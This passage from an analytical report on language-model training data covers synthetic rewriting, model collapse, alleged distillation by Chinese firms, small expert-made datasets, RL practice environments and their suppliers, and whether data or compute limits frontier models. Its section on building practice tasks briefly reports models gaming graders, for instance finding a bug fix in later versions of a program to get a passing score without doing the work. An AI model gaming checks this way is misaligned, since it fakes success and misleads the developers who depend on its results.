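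Step 3 took about 14,700 hours on H100 graphics processors, or one hour for every 33 million tokens. An earlier project, REWIRE, used a 70-billion-parameter model and needed roughly 352,000 hours for 400 billion tokens.

Using a larger generator seems to help very little. With the word-problem format, models trained on text from a 1-billion-parameter generator averaged 15.3 on 12 benchmarks, and those trained on text from a 27-billion-parameter generator averaged 14.8. Even a 6.2-billion-parameter model learned as much from the small generator's text as from the large one's. A model can therefore learn from text that a smaller model rewrote, which suggests that the benefit comes mostly from the new format rather than the generator's knowledge.

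Models trained on SmolLM2's text were better than those trained on text from a Qwen 3 model of the same size, even though SmolLM2 gave a complete solution in only 68 percent of its word problems, compared with 100 percent for Qwen. Niklaus and colleagues attribute this to the greater variety in SmolLM2's text. Of 1,000 Qwen texts, 115 began with the same words, while the most common opening in SmolLM2's texts appeared three times.

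### What happens when synthetic text replaces web text

Niklaus and colleagues tested whether rewritten text can replace web text by training 1.2-billion-parameter models on 21 billion tokens each. A 1-billion-parameter generator wrote the synthetic text from high-quality FineWeb pages. The table shows the models' average scores on the 12 benchmarks. Models trained only on the original pages scored 11.8, and models trained on DCLM-Baseline, the best web dataset in the comparison, scored 13.8.

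| Format | Synthetic text only | Half synthetic, half web |
|---|---|---|
| Word problems | 15.2 | 15.3 |
| Tables | 13.7 | 14.8 |
| Questions and answers | 13.1 | 14.5 |
| Tutorials | 12.3 | 14.3 |

Models trained only on synthetic text, in any of the four formats, outperformed models trained on the pages that text was made from. Adding original text improved results further, and the mixtures beat DCLM-Baseline every time. When Niklaus and colleagues varied the synthetic share from 10 to 90 percent, models did best at 60 to 80 percent. Repeat runs typically differed by less than half a point, so most of these gaps are larger than chance would explain.

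The gains in test scores are less certain to reflect general ability, because text in the form of questions and tables resembles the tests, as Niklaus and colleagues acknowledge. When SmolLM2 generated the text, the table format raised the score on SQuAD, the test on short passages, by almost 19 points, but lowered the score on HellaSwag from 9.3 to 7.7. Models trained only on openly licensed text were also weak on HellaSwag, so ordinary people's informal writing again seems hard to replace.

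Kang, Ardalani and colleagues (2025), in *Demystifying Synthetic Data in LLM Pre-training*, avoided the problem of test formats by measuring loss on human-written text from Wikipedia and 14 other collections. They trained over 1,000 models with up to 3 billion parameters on up to 200 billion tokens. The training text was ordinary web pages, web pages rewritten by a 7-billion-parameter model, textbook chapters the same model wrote from web-derived keywords and outlines, or a mixture.

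Rewritten text alone was no better than web text. But at the larger data budgets, a mixture of one third rewritten text and two thirds web text reached the same loss as web text with a fifth to a tenth of the training. Textbook chapters alone were clearly worse than web text. A mixture with one third textbooks did better than web text after about 20 billion tokens, while a mixture with two thirds never did. In a finer search, the best share of rewritten text settled at around 30 percent.

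This is well below the 60 to 80 percent that Niklaus and colleagues found. They scored models on question-answering tests, which favour models trained on text in a question-and-answer format, whereas Kang and colleagues measured how well models predict many kinds of human writing. The fivefold to tenfold saving was also measured against unfiltered web text. Filtering alone saved a similar amount in the FineWeb-Edu example, so rewriting may partly be another way of cleaning up bad pages. It can't be only that, because Niklaus and colleagues started from pages that had already passed a strict filter.

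Late in training, the choice between real and synthetic text may hardly matter. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) compares three 10-billion-token training runs that started from the same pretrained model. One used real web pages, one used questions and answers that a model had written from such pages, and one used both. The average scores were 44.0, 44.1 and 43.9 percent respectively, up from 37.3 before this training. The developers chose the real pages, which gave slightly better results on knowledge and mathematics.

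Two extrapolations suggest that large models may need more human text than these experiments indicate. *K2-Horizon* fitted scaling laws to small models and found that mathematical and instruction-style data helped at first and then levelled off, while web text became more useful as models grew. It predicted that the mixture that was best for a 1.5-billion-parameter model would be the worst of three at 32 billion parameters, though only by about two points. Kang and colleagues likewise found that larger models tolerate a high synthetic share less well.

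### A corpus grown from Wikipedia

The French company PleIAs went further and removed all ordinary web text. *It's All Training* (2026) presents SYNTH, a corpus of almost 80 billion tokens that models wrote from 58,698 Wikipedia articles. The source passages contained about 80 million tokens, so the corpus is roughly a thousand times as large. For each passage, one model wrote questions in varied styles and languages, and another wrote reasoning and answers based on the passage and a related one.

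PleIAs trained a 600-million-parameter model on SYNTH and two identical models on human text, one on all of English Wikipedia and the other on educational documents. The SYNTH model led by 16 to 17 percentage points on multiple-choice tests, even after the other two had extra training in answering such questions. But in the comparison by Niklaus and colleagues, SYNTH scored only 10.0, below even the high-quality FineWeb pages. Niklaus and colleagues trained for 21 billion tokens, compared with 158 billion at PleIAs, and presented the questions in a different form. The advantage of a wholly synthetic corpus evidently depends a lot on how researchers train and test the model.

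SYNTH was very good at teaching the facts in its source articles. When PleIAs asked models to describe subjects from those articles, its own 600-million-parameter model got 79 percent of its checkable claims right. A Qwen3 model of the same size, which had trained on over 200 times as many tokens, got 66 percent right.

PleIAs's largest model did much worse on subjects outside its source articles. PleIAs asked it about 600 subjects that were on Wikipedia but not in those articles. The model declined to answer for 67 percent of them, compared with 20 percent for subjects in the articles, and the accuracy of its claims fell from 82 to 62 percent. A web-trained model that uses about as many parameters per token declined only 7 percent of the time and was 81 percent accurate.

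Even SYNTH depended on much more human writing than 80 million tokens, most of it indirectly. The models that generated its questions and answers were trained on web text, and PleIAs taught them the task with examples from an unnamed frontier model.

### How rare facts disappear

A rewritten page is often shorter than the original. In *Data-efficient pre-training by scaling synthetic megadocs* (2026), web pages averaged 1,243 tokens and their rewritten versions 708, partly because the researchers capped the length at 1,024. Shortening a page means leaving something out, and a generator will tend to drop unusual details first. If a model trained on that output then writes the training text for its successor, the losses can accumulate.

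This can happen even with a perfect generator. Suppose a corpus has 10,000 texts. A hundred facts appear in one text each, another hundred in five texts each, and another hundred in 50 texts each. A model memorises the corpus and writes 10,000 new texts, each a copy of an old text chosen at random. The next model trains only on the new texts, and so on. The chance that a particular text is not chosen in a given round is (1 − 1/10,000)^10,000, or about 37 percent. The table shows how many facts of each kind survive on average.

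| Generation | Facts in 1 text | Facts in 5 texts | Facts in 50 texts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human corpus | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| 1 | 63 | 99 | 100 |
| 2 | 47 | 96 | 100 |
| 5 | 27 | 79 | 100 |
| 10 | 16 | 58 | 100 |

When each model is trained on the output of the one before it, a rare fact that one model loses never returns, because no later model has seen it. This process is usually called model collapse, and it is the core of the argument in *AI Models Collapse When Trained on Recursively Generated Data* (Ilia Shumailov and colleagues, 2024). A test that covered only common facts would show no decline.

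Real generators can lose rare facts faster than this. Many of them never choose the least likely tokens, which keeps the text sensible but rules out unusual statements from the start. Wang, Qi and colleagues (2025), in *Data Value in the Age of Scaling*, worked out what this does to a mixture of human and synthetic data. They ranked facts from the most to the least common and assumed that

- in human data, the fact with rank i appears with a probability proportional to 1/i^β
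- synthetic data follows the same pattern up to rank k and contains nothing rarer
- a share π of the training data is human

A fact with rank i appears about once in every i^β items, up to a constant factor. The first k^β or so items, whether human or synthetic, therefore cover the facts up to rank k. Rarer facts appear only in the human share, π, so they start to appear after roughly k^β/π items in total. Between k^β and k^β/π items, more data hardly helps.

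With k = 70, β = 2 and one human item in 16, the two points are at 4,900 and 78,400 items. Wang and colleagues tested the formula on photographs in 100 classes, some common and some rare, using distorted copies as the synthetic data. Performance improved quickly, then slowly, and then the rare classes caught up, much as the formula predicts. The test used a small image classifier, and the only other confirmation was a simulation, so nobody has yet shown that language models go through the same phases in pretraining.

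### Keeping the human text

In that model, what a developer learns about rare facts depends on the number of human items, which is π times the size of the corpus. Replacing human text with synthetic text lowers this number, but adding synthetic text to the human text does not. Matthias Gerstgrasser and colleagues made the same distinction in *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?* (2024), a reply to the collapse argument. They proved that, for simple linear models, the error stays below a fixed limit if each generation's output is added to the original data. If the output replaces the original data, the error keeps growing.

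In the example with 10,000 texts, a developer who keeps the human corpus and adds ten synthetic batches of the same size still has all 300 facts, but the rare ones can become harder to learn. A fact that appears once in the human corpus and in none of the synthetic batches now appears once in 110,000 texts instead of once in 10,000. The developer can make up for this by repeating the human texts more often.

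Kang and colleagues found no sign of collapse in models trained on rewritten text, although earlier work by Elvis Dohmatob and colleagues had suggested that even 1 percent synthetic data could cause it. Training on generated textbook chapters did produce a pattern like the one theories of collapse predict. This difference makes sense because a rewritten page takes its facts from a human document, while a generated textbook contains only what the generator learned in training and happened to include. But the experiment covered only one generation of synthetic text, so it can't rule out a slow decline over many generations.

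Developers who keep their archives of human writing have little reason to fear the extreme version of model collapse. *K2-Horizon* and Trinity Large both used corpora that were more than half human-written, and *K2-Horizon* also based some of its synthetic text on passages from an index of 994 million web documents. But archives don't cover events after their last update or things that nobody wrote down.

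### Who loses bargaining power?

Rewriting makes it easier for a developer to buy a text once and never return to its owner. Without rewriting, training on a small collection soon stops improving the model. *Generating Pretraining Tokens from Organic Data for Data-Bound Scaling* (2026) reports that a small model scored 48.4 percent on average when trained on plenty of fresh text, but only 43.6 percent when trained repeatedly on the same 0.4 billion tokens until it stopped improving. A developer with too little text would pay for more, but rewriting provides some of the same benefit for less money.

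PleIAs, for example, expanded about 90 million tokens of telecommunications standards and 3 million from Wikipedia into 460 million synthetic tokens, then trained its 600-million-parameter model on the result. The model's score on a telecommunications test rose from 41.6 to 56.7 percent. On a separate set of 50 questions, a version that used only Wikipedia articles scored 58.7 out of 100, and the version with the standards scored 67.8. So the standards improved the model's results, but PleIAs needed only one copy of them.

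This hurts the owner of a fixed archive more than the owner of a source that keeps producing new facts. Rewriting last year's newspapers can't supply this year's news, although a developer may be able to get the same news from another outlet. An owner can also try to use the licence to forbid rewriting or charge extra for it.

Rewriting also lets badly written text compete with good text. Niklaus and colleagues took pages with the lowest ratings for educational value and used a model to rewrite them as tutorials. Models trained on an equal mix of these tutorials and high-quality pages scored 13.0, versus 11.8 for models trained on the high-quality pages alone. If that holds for larger models, owners of well-written text face many more competitors than the filtering results suggested.

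A few companies have become large suppliers of processed data. About 70 percent of the 12.5 trillion tokens used to train the model in *Motif 3* (2026) come from collections released by NVIDIA, which include web text and synthetic text. No source in the raw web supplies nearly as large a share of tokens. NVIDIA has little control over that model because anyone can download the collections, but it could decide not to publish the next collection.

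### Strong models as data sources

Rewriting needs only a small open model, so it gives no one much power over the supply of generators. Distillation is different because it needs a strong model, and only a few companies have the strongest. Their outputs are valuable, hard to replace and held by few. They are only partly excludable, because a company that sells access to a model has to show its customers the answers. (How far a company or government can restrict that access is a question for the section on rules.)

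In September 2026, the US National Security Agency, the FBI and the cybersecurity agency CISA alleged in a joint advisory that six Chinese companies had distilled leading American models on an industrial scale since late 2024. The advisory named DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI, as Stan (2026) reports in *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms*. China dismissed the claims, according to ABC News' *China hits back at US claims of 'malicious' AI distillation* (2026).

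There is good evidence that Chinese developers use distillation, training their models on the output of American ones. Reuters reviewed more than 300 Chinese academic papers, patents, company disclosures, job advertisements and government documents for *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (2026), and found increasingly sophisticated ways of doing this. Distillation is common and not in itself illegal, but OpenAI's and Anthropic's terms restrict its use for building competing models.

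It is much less clear how much of China's progress distillation explains. The published accusations describe attempts to extract data but do not measure what the data contributed, as EconoTimes points out in *U.S. Agencies Accuse Six Chinese AI Firms of Model Distillation* (2026). To measure that, someone would have to train the same model with and without the American outputs, and no such comparison is public.

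Kang and colleagues found that a 70-billion-parameter generator wrote no better pretraining text than one with 8 billion parameters, and Niklaus and colleagues found much the same. This suggests that a Chinese developer would gain little by using the best American models to rewrite web pages. It would more likely benefit from outputs that a weaker model can't produce, such as solutions to hard problems or records of long tasks. When PleIAs removed the reasoning from SYNTH, its model's multiple-choice score barely changed, but its average on open-ended questions fell from 24.3 to 22.0 percent, with losses of 9 to 10 points on tests of truthfulness and nuclear engineering. That reasoning came from a small model trained to imitate a frontier one, so the result is only a rough guide to the value of a frontier model's own reasoning.

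The answer matters to the US government because it restricts sales of advanced chips to China. Distillation could weaken those restrictions, Reuters notes, by letting Chinese developers build on abilities that American companies paid to develop. *US and Chinese AI labs are quietly building on each other's models* (Hsiao, 2026) reports that prominent American developers also build products on open Chinese models. Once a developer publishes a model trained on a stronger one's output, anyone can use it to generate training text, which leaves the stronger model's owner in much the same position as a newspaper whose articles have been copied onto other people's blogs.

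## Are expert-made examples and practice tasks worth more than web text?

Expert-made material is worth far more per example than web text. In two experiments from 2025, training a good model on about a thousand worked solutions roughly doubled its score on a hard mathematics exam in one case and more than tripled it in the other. A thousand extra web pages would have had no measurable effect. But the solutions seem to have worked because the model had already been trained on a lot of mathematics. Particular sets of solutions also seem replaceable, since two different sets produced large gains. Developers have this material made to order, so a supplier that refuses to sell can expect a competitor to make something similar.

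### What developers buy

Besides worked solutions and ratings, developers pay experts for rubrics, which are scoring checklists for work that has no single right answer. A rubric for a legal memo might give one point for naming the right court and two for spotting a missed deadline. A newer product is the environment, a simulated workplace where a model practises tasks and receives scores.

Barber and Denain gathered information about this market from 18 people at AI developers and environment companies, for a newsletter from the research group Epoch AI. They describe environments that copy Airbnb, Excel and the Bloomberg terminal, a system for financial data. One copy of an application can support hundreds of tasks. Mathematics and coding came first because their answers are easy to check. Demand is now growing for office tasks such as filing expense reports or updating customer records.

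### How a practice task changes a model

Suppose a developer wants a model to get better at spreadsheets. A supplier might build one task like this:

1. An engineer makes a working copy of a spreadsheet program and loads it with sales data.
2. An expert writes the instruction, such as "make a pivot table of revenue by region", and a reference solution.
3. The engineer writes a grader, a program that compares the model's table with the reference and returns 1 or 0.
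4. A second expert solves the task without seeing the reference, which shows that it can be done.
5. The team lets a model try the task, looks for ways to get a 1 without doing the work, and repairs the grader.

The last step can take many rounds. In coding tasks, for example, models have found the fix for a bug by looking at later versions of the same program. The people Barber and Denain interviewed consistently said resistance to such cheating was the most important mark of quality.

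During training, the model attempts the task many times, and a common algorithm called GRPO compares each attempt's score with the group's average. If 4 of 64 attempts succeed, and a success scores 1 and a failure 0, the average is 0.0625. Each success is then about 0.94 above the average and each failure about 0.06 below it. The algorithm adjusts the model's parameters to make the steps in the successful attempts more likely and those in the failed ones slightly less likely.

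If all 64 attempts fail, every difference is zero and the model learns nothing. Developers therefore want the model to pass a new task at least 2 or 3 percent of the time. At a pass rate of 2 percent, the chance of at least one success in 64 attempts is 1 − 0.98^64, or 73 percent, compared with 6 percent at a pass rate of 0.1 percent. A task that the model always passes is just as useless, and one researcher suggested dropping tasks at a pass rate of around 70 percent. Tasks therefore stop being useful as models improve, and a supplier can't keep selling the same collection for long.

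### A thousand examples

The evidence for very small sets goes back to *LIMA*, in which Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2023) trained Meta's 65-billion-parameter LLaMA on 1,000 prompts with good answers, about 750,000 tokens in total. Before that, the model had only been through pretraining. Crowd workers compared the resulting model's answers to 300 new prompts with those of commercial assistants. In 43 percent of the comparisons with GPT-4, then the leading model, they preferred the LIMA model's answer or saw no significant difference. The LIMA model also tended to beat a LLaMA model of the same size trained on 52,000 examples.

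Three quarters of LIMA's 1,000 examples were web text that anyone could read, rather than the work of hired experts. Zhou and colleagues took these 750 examples from Stack Exchange, wikiHow and Reddit, and wrote another 200 themselves. They added value mainly by choosing the web text well.

Two groups got similar results for mathematical reasoning in 2025. For *s1*, Muennighoff, Yang and colleagues (2025) collected 59,029 questions and had Google's Gemini write out its reasoning and answer for each. They removed badly formatted questions and those that either of two smaller models could solve, then picked 1,000 from 50 fields, favouring those with long solutions. They trained Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, an open Chinese model, on this set for 26 minutes. Its score on the 2024 American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME), a contest for strong high-school students, rose from 26.7 to 50.0 percent,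 and reached 56.7 percent when they made the model reason for longer before answering.

In *LIMO*, Ye, Huang and colleagues (2025) trained the same model on 817 problems chosen from tens of millions. They also trained it on two much larger public sets. MATH500 is another set of competition problems.

| Training set | Examples | AIME 2024 | MATH500 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | | 16.5 | 79.4 |
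| NuminaMath sample | 100,000 | 6.5 | 59.2 |
| OpenThoughts | 114,000 | 50.2 | 80.6 |
| LIMO | 817 | 57.1 | 94.8 |

Training on 817 well-chosen examples more than tripled the model's score, while training on a hundred thousand poorly chosen ones made the model worse. (The starting model's AIME score is lower here than in the s1 experiment, probably because Ye and colleagues averaged 16 attempts per problem.)

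On the AIME, a model trained on a thousand examples chosen by Muennighoff and colleagues scored 50.0, compared with 36.7 for a model trained on a random thousand from the same pool and 53.3 for one trained on the whole pool. The AIME has only 30 problems a year, so each is worth 3.3 points. The model trained on the chosen examples therefore solved one problem fewer than the one trained on the whole pool, a difference well within chance. It solved four more than the one trained on the random thousand, and also did better on MATH500 and a science test. This suggests that selection matters, but it doesn't measure the effect precisely.

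### Did the examples teach anything new?

Zhou and colleagues argued that a model learns almost all its knowledge and abilities in pretraining, and that later training mostly teaches it which style and format to use. They called this the superficial alignment hypothesis. Muennighoff and colleagues explained their own result in much the same way. The hypothesis would also explain why their training set worked even though an automatic grader judged only 53.6 percent of its solutions correct. If the model was mainly learning to reason at length and check its work, wrong final answers in the training set would do little harm.

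To test this idea, Ye and colleagues trained an older model of the same size, Qwen1.5-32B-Chat, on the same 817 examples. It scored 10.0 on the AIME, against 57.1 for the newer model. The two models have the same architecture, but the newer one's pretraining included better mathematics and code. Alibaba, which developed both models, had also post-trained them, so the comparison can't completely isolate the effect of pretraining.

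Reinforcement learning can work with even less data. Two studies trained models on a single problem, attempted over and over. In *Mirage or Method?* (2025), this brought a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model to 65.2 percent on MATH500, compared with 71.0 percent after training on the full set. The training helped only on kinds of tasks that the model was already good at. The earlier study, *Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning in Large Language Models with One Training Example* (2025), found that almost any problem worked, unless it was so hard that the model rarely solved it. For some problems, most of the gain may have come from fixing the format of the answers, and the same was true of much of the gain from the full set.

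*Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity* turns the question into one about the amount of information:

complexity of a task, given a model = length of the shortest program that uses the model and reaches a chosen score on the task

The program includes any examples, prompts or parameter changes it needs. Nobody can compute the true minimum length, but any program that works gives an upper limit. For some tasks, a program of 151 kilobytes, about the size of one photograph, was enough for strong performance. This only partly supports the hypothesis. Starting from a model that had only been pretrained, reaching the best scores could take programs of megabytes or even gigabytes. After post-training, far shorter programs reached the same scores. Post-training had apparently made abilities much easier to use, even where it hadn't created them.

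Other evidence limits the hypothesis. *Represented but misread* (2026) cites work by Mohit Raghavendra and colleagues showing that gains keep growing with more post-training data. In its own experiments, the hypothesis held for how models represent a text internally, but not for the models as a whole. In some models, less of the information in those representations was available at the point where the model gave its answer.

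If pretraining supplies the ability and a small set of examples brings it out, neither is worth much without the other. The Shapley value from the second section can divide the credit for LIMO's score of 57.1 between them. The starting model scored 16.5 without the 817 examples, and an untrained model given only those examples would presumably score 0.

| Order of arrival | Earlier training adds | The 817 examples add |
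|---|---|---|
| Earlier training first | 16.5 | 40.6 |
| The 817 examples first | 57.1 | 0 |
| Average | 36.8 | 20.3 |

Each example gets about 0.025 points. If the earlier training used a billion documents (a round number for illustration), each document gets less than a ten-millionth of a point. One LIMO solution would be worth over 600,000 times as much as an average document, although the documents together still get most of the credit. The 817 solutions would be worth much less to a developer who already had the s1 set, because the two sets teach similar habits.

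### When a thousand examples are not enough

Small models seem to need far more examples. *OpenThoughts* (Guha, Marten and colleagues, 2025) reports AIME 2024 scores for several generations of a 7-billion-parameter model.

| Model | Examples | AIME 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct (starting model) | | 15.0 |
| Bespoke-Stratos | 17,000 | 14.3 |
| OpenThinker | 114,000 | 29.3 |
| OpenThinker2 | 1 million | 60.7 |
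| OpenThinker3 | 1.2 million | 69.0 |

Training on seventeen thousand examples did not raise this exam score. The researchers also chose their questions better with each generation, so quantity can't explain all of the improvement. But when they trained the same starting model on LIMO and, separately, on an improved version of the s1 set, neither resulting model did as well as the one trained on their own large set.

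More data also keeps improving agent skills, meaning the ability to do long computer tasks such as repairing software. In *OpenThoughts-Agent*, Raoof, Zhuang and colleagues (2026) trained an 8-billion-parameter model on 10,000 examples from each of 95 sources of tasks. On a test of repairing real programs, the model scored 32 percent with the best source and 0 with the worst-ranked one. On a test of command-line work, scores ranged from 0.4 to 11 percent. The best source for command-line work, questions from a Stack Exchange forum for computer enthusiasts, was not the best for repairs.

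Raoof and colleagues then combined the better sources into a set of 100,000 examples. Training on this set raised a 32-billion-parameter model's average over seven tests from 22.8 to 44.8 percent. The tasks came from public forums, open software projects and other models, so nobody had to buy them from a supplier. A developer that lost access to commercial suppliers could still train a useful agent. No developer has published a comparison with an agent trained on commercial tasks, so we don't know how much worse it would be.

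### What the tasks cost and who sells them

Most tasks cost between $200 and $2,000, according to Barber and Denain, and an especially complex one can cost $20,000. Copies of websites cost about $20,000 each. SemiAnalysis reports that OpenAI bought hundreds of them, which it can reuse for later models. A high-quality copy of a complex product such as Slack can cost around $300,000.

Training on a task also takes compute. Mechanize's *Cheap RL tasks will waste compute* assumes 64 attempts of 500,000 tokens each, at $15 per million tokens, or $480 per training run. Five runs would cost $2,400. Mechanize sells such tasks, so it has a reason to justify high prices, and large developers may pay less for their own compute. Still, saving $500 on a task makes little sense if a faulty grader wastes most of the compute.

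The total spending is large but much smaller than spending on compute. The Information reported in September 2025 that Anthropic had discussed spending over $1 billion on environments in the following year. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* puts Anthropic's spending on compute and infrastructure at nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026 alone.

The best figures for any supplier are for Mercor, a San Francisco company that recruits doctors, lawyers and other professionals to train models. *OpenAI、Anthropic背后的AI“数据工厂”，被曝上半年营收41.6亿，超过去年全年* (茄子, 2026) relays numbers that The Information took from a financial document. Mercor's revenue was $614 million in the first half of 2026, more than in all of 2025, and about 91 percent of it came from foundation model companies. Mercor paid roughly two thirds of its revenue to its experts. In November, its chief executive announced a $750 million funding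 round in *Organizing human intelligence for the entire economy* (Foody, 2026). The round valued Mercor at $20 billion, twice as much as a year earlier.

A civil rights attorney can earn $400 an hour to train AI models, according to PYMNTS's *AI Labs Pay Lawyers $400 an Hour to Train Models* (2026). If two thirds of a $2,000 task goes to the expert, that pays for a little over three hours of the attorney's time. Foody writes that Mercor has more than five million experts in its network. Two thirds of $614 million is only about $80 for each of them, so most can't have done much paid work in those six months.

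Mercor's competitors include Surge AI, Scale AI, Handshake and Turing. None publishes its market share, but some large customers have moved their business. In June 2025, Meta bought 49 percent of Scale AI, and Google and OpenAI reportedly moved work away from Scale. Meta suspended its own work with Mercor after a security breach in March 2026 and had not resumed it by July, but Mercor's revenue kept growing. Developers are also building more environments themselves, partly to avoid suppliers' margins and to keep their training priorities secret.

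New suppliers have had little trouble raising money. Deutscher (2026) reports that Snorkel AI raised $350 million in September 2026 at a valuation of $3.5 billion (*Training data provider Snorkel AI raises $350M at $3.5B valuation*). The Information reports that a Chinese company reached a valuation of $1 billion with only $30 million in orders (*Why China’s Answer to Surge AI Got a $1 Billion Valuation*), and that Mercor plans to open an office in Asia and hopes to sell to Chinese developers too (*Mercor Plans Asia Expansion as Demand for AI Training Data Grows*).

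### What users' sessions add

A programmer who keeps, edits or deletes code that a model wrote is giving a free rating of the model's work on a real task. The company that runs the product collects these ratings, within the limits of its privacy terms. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have such data from their assistants, and Cursor from its code editor. Barber and Denain note that Cursor can turn user data into training tasks, and Sequoia Capital's *Building the GitHub for RL Environments* describes Cursor's Composer model as optimised for that editor.

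There is little public evidence of how much this data is worth. Cursor reported in September 2025 that it had retrained its autocomplete model on users' decisions to accept or reject suggestions. The new version made 21 percent fewer suggestions, and its acceptance rate was 28 percent higher. The product improved, but making fewer suggestions can by itself raise the acceptance rate, and Cursor did not compare user data with the same amount of purchased data.

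The case is stronger for search engines, which learn from what people click. In 2024, a US federal court found that Google's much larger volume of user data helped it produce better results than its rivals. A year later, the court ordered Google to share some of that data with qualified competitors. But the finding is about ranking search results and may not apply to language models that write code.

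### Is the data itself scarce?

Purchased tasks and examples meet two of the four conditions from the first section. They are valuable as a group, or developers would not spend so much on them. They are also excludable, because a supplier can keep them off the public web and sell them under contract. But they are not hard to replace. A developer that can't buy one company's spreadsheet tasks can order others, and good tasks for the next model have yet to be written. And no small group of suppliers holds them all, because developers also make their own.

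Two founders told Barber and Denain that an exclusive deal costs four to five times as much as a non-exclusive one. A supplier that could sell the same task to four or five developers would earn about as much from non-exclusive deals, so the higher price need not mean that the task is irreplaceable.

Experts are not the main bottleneck either, at least in fields with many practitioners. One founder said that finding them "isn't that hard" and that the difficult part is managing them and controlling quality. A contract lawyer or accountant who charges too much can be replaced by one of thousands of others, though a field with only a dozen leading specialists would be different. The main shortage seems to be of organisations that can turn many people's work into thousands of tasks with reliable graders. Such an organisation takes time to build, but a competitor can hire the same people and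 copy its methods.

A supplier's customer relationships matter more to it than its stock of finished tasks. A supplier with a large contract learns where the developer's models fail, so it knows what to build next. But a few customers account for most of the revenue and can take their orders elsewhere, so they have at least as much power in the relationship as the supplier.

User sessions come closer to meeting all four conditions. A rival can hire programmers to imitate users, but it can't easily reproduce millions of people doing their own work. The company that runs the product also decides who sees the records, and that company is often the AI developer itself. Cursor and business software companies are the main outsiders that could withhold records, but AI developers can use the copies of applications that environment companies build as a substitute.

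## Is data or compute the tighter limit on frontier models?

At the end of 2026, compute is probably still the tighter limit on general pretraining. Developers can find enough text for the largest training runs, and they can stretch it by training on good pages several times. If compute keeps growing at its recent pace, public human text could become the tighter limit around 2030. It already is the tighter limit in small languages and some specialised subjects.

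### A bigger model on the same text

We can tell which limit is tighter by comparing how much the loss would fall if we doubled the model or doubled the text. The comparison is fair because either change doubles the training compute. We can make it using the scaling law from the first section, with the constants from Besiroglu and colleagues, by holding the text at 20 trillion tokens and letting the model grow.

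| Parameters | Training compute (operations) | Loss from limited size | Loss from limited text |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 billion | 8.4 × 10^23 | 0.182 | 0.028 |
| 70 billion | 8.4 × 10^24 | 0.081 | 0.028 |
| 700 billion | 8.4 × 10^25 | 0.037 | 0.028 |
| 7 trillion | 8.4 × 10^26 | 0.016 | 0.028 |
| No limit | No limit | 0 | 0.028 |

The last column is the same at every model size, so however large the model gets, its loss stays above about 1.85 (1.817 + 0.028) unless the developer finds more text. At 70 billion parameters, doubling the model lowers the loss by 0.017 and doubling the text lowers it by only 0.006, so size is the tighter limit. At 7 trillion parameters, doubling the model lowers the loss by only 0.004, less than the 0.006 from doubling the text, so text is the tighter limit.

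A developer with a fixed compute budget can avoid both extremes. For 5 × 10^26 operations, roughly what Mohri and colleagues assume for the largest current runs, the formula gives the lowest loss at about 2.3 trillion parameters and 36 trillion tokens. DeepSeek's 33 trillion tokens show that a developer can collect about that much. Ten times the compute would require about 110 trillion tokens.

The formula probably understates the demand for text in two ways. First, developers often train a smaller model on more text than the formula recommends, because a smaller model is cheaper to run. Patel and Han say that frontier models exceed the recommended ratio of text to model size by up to 100 times. Second, the formula assumes that extra text lowers the loss by the same amount whatever the size of the model. *Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining* (Xu, Wu and colleagues, 2026) reports that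 larger models gained more from extra text, based on models of five sizes trained on four amounts of text. This is plausible because a small model has little capacity to learn from more text. But the largest model tested had 1.4 billion parameters and the largest dataset had 400 million tokens, so the size of the error for frontier models is unknown.

### How much text is left?

The best-known forecast comes from Villalobos, Ho and colleagues at Epoch AI. In *Will we run out of data?* (2022), they predicted that high-quality text would probably run out before 2026. In a 2024 revision, they put the usable stock of public human text at about 300 trillion tokens, with a plausible range of 100 trillion to 1,000 trillion. They expected developers to train on datasets of about that size between 2026 and 2032, or slightly earlier if developers trained small models on a lot of text.

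That window has now opened, and nobody outside the leading companies knows how close they are to using up the stock. The largest published token count in the first section is 33 trillion, about a ninth of the estimated stock, but the strongest American developers don't publish theirs. Patel and Han mention "hundreds of trillions of tokens" when they compare a frontier model to a container ship, but they give no source. If that number is right, and most of those tokens are distinct human text, some developers have nearly used up the stock.

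*Pre-training under infinite compute* (Kim, Kotha and colleagues, 2025) cites earlier work in which pretraining compute grows fourfold each year and web text grows by only 3 percent. Under the scaling law, four times the compute requires almost twice as much text. By this rough calculation, demand that starts at 36 trillion tokens in late 2026 would pass 300 trillion after a little over three years, around the start of 2030. That date falls inside Epoch AI's window, though the calculation leaves out repetition, synthetic text and any slowdown in spending on chips.

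The stock of usable text also depends on how strictly a developer filters it. DCLM-Baseline, the strictly filtered dataset described earlier, has only 3.8 trillion tokens. A developer who used only text of that standard would have run out some time ago, and Reflection was already repeating code and English web pages to fill its training run. The best text therefore runs out first, and the developer then has to choose between using worse pages, using synthetic ones and repeating the best.

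### Reading the same text again

The standard formula for repeated text comes from *Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models* (2023), by a group led by Niklas Muennighoff, who later led the s1 project too. It converts several passes over a dataset into an equivalent amount of fresh text:

fresh equivalent = U × [1 + R* × (1 − e^(−R/R*))]

U is the number of distinct tokens, R is the number of passes after the first, and R* is a constant that determines how quickly repeated text loses value. The first few repeats are worth almost as much as new text. As R grows, the exponential shrinks towards zero and the total approaches a ceiling of U × (1 + R*). R* was about 15.4 in the 2023 study.

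| Passes over the text | Worth as much as this many passes over fresh text |
|---|---|
| 2 | 2.0 |
| 4 | 3.7 |
| 16 | 10.6 |
| 40 | 15.2 |
| No limit | 16.4 |

Training on 300 trillion tokens four times would be about as useful as training once on 1,100 trillion different tokens. Because demand for data nearly doubles every year, that would postpone the shortage by only about two years.

The formula is too generous for heavy repetition. It implies that another pass can never hurt, but a model that sees the same text too often starts to memorise it and gets worse at predicting anything else, which is called overfitting. The 2023 study left most of the runs where this happened out of its fit, as Kim and colleagues point out. Lovelace, Belardi and colleagues (2026), in *Prescriptive Scaling Laws for Data Constrained Training*, went back to the ordinary scaling law, counted every repeated token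 as fresh, and added a penalty:

L = E + A/N^a + B/(U × (1 + R))^b + P × R × N/U

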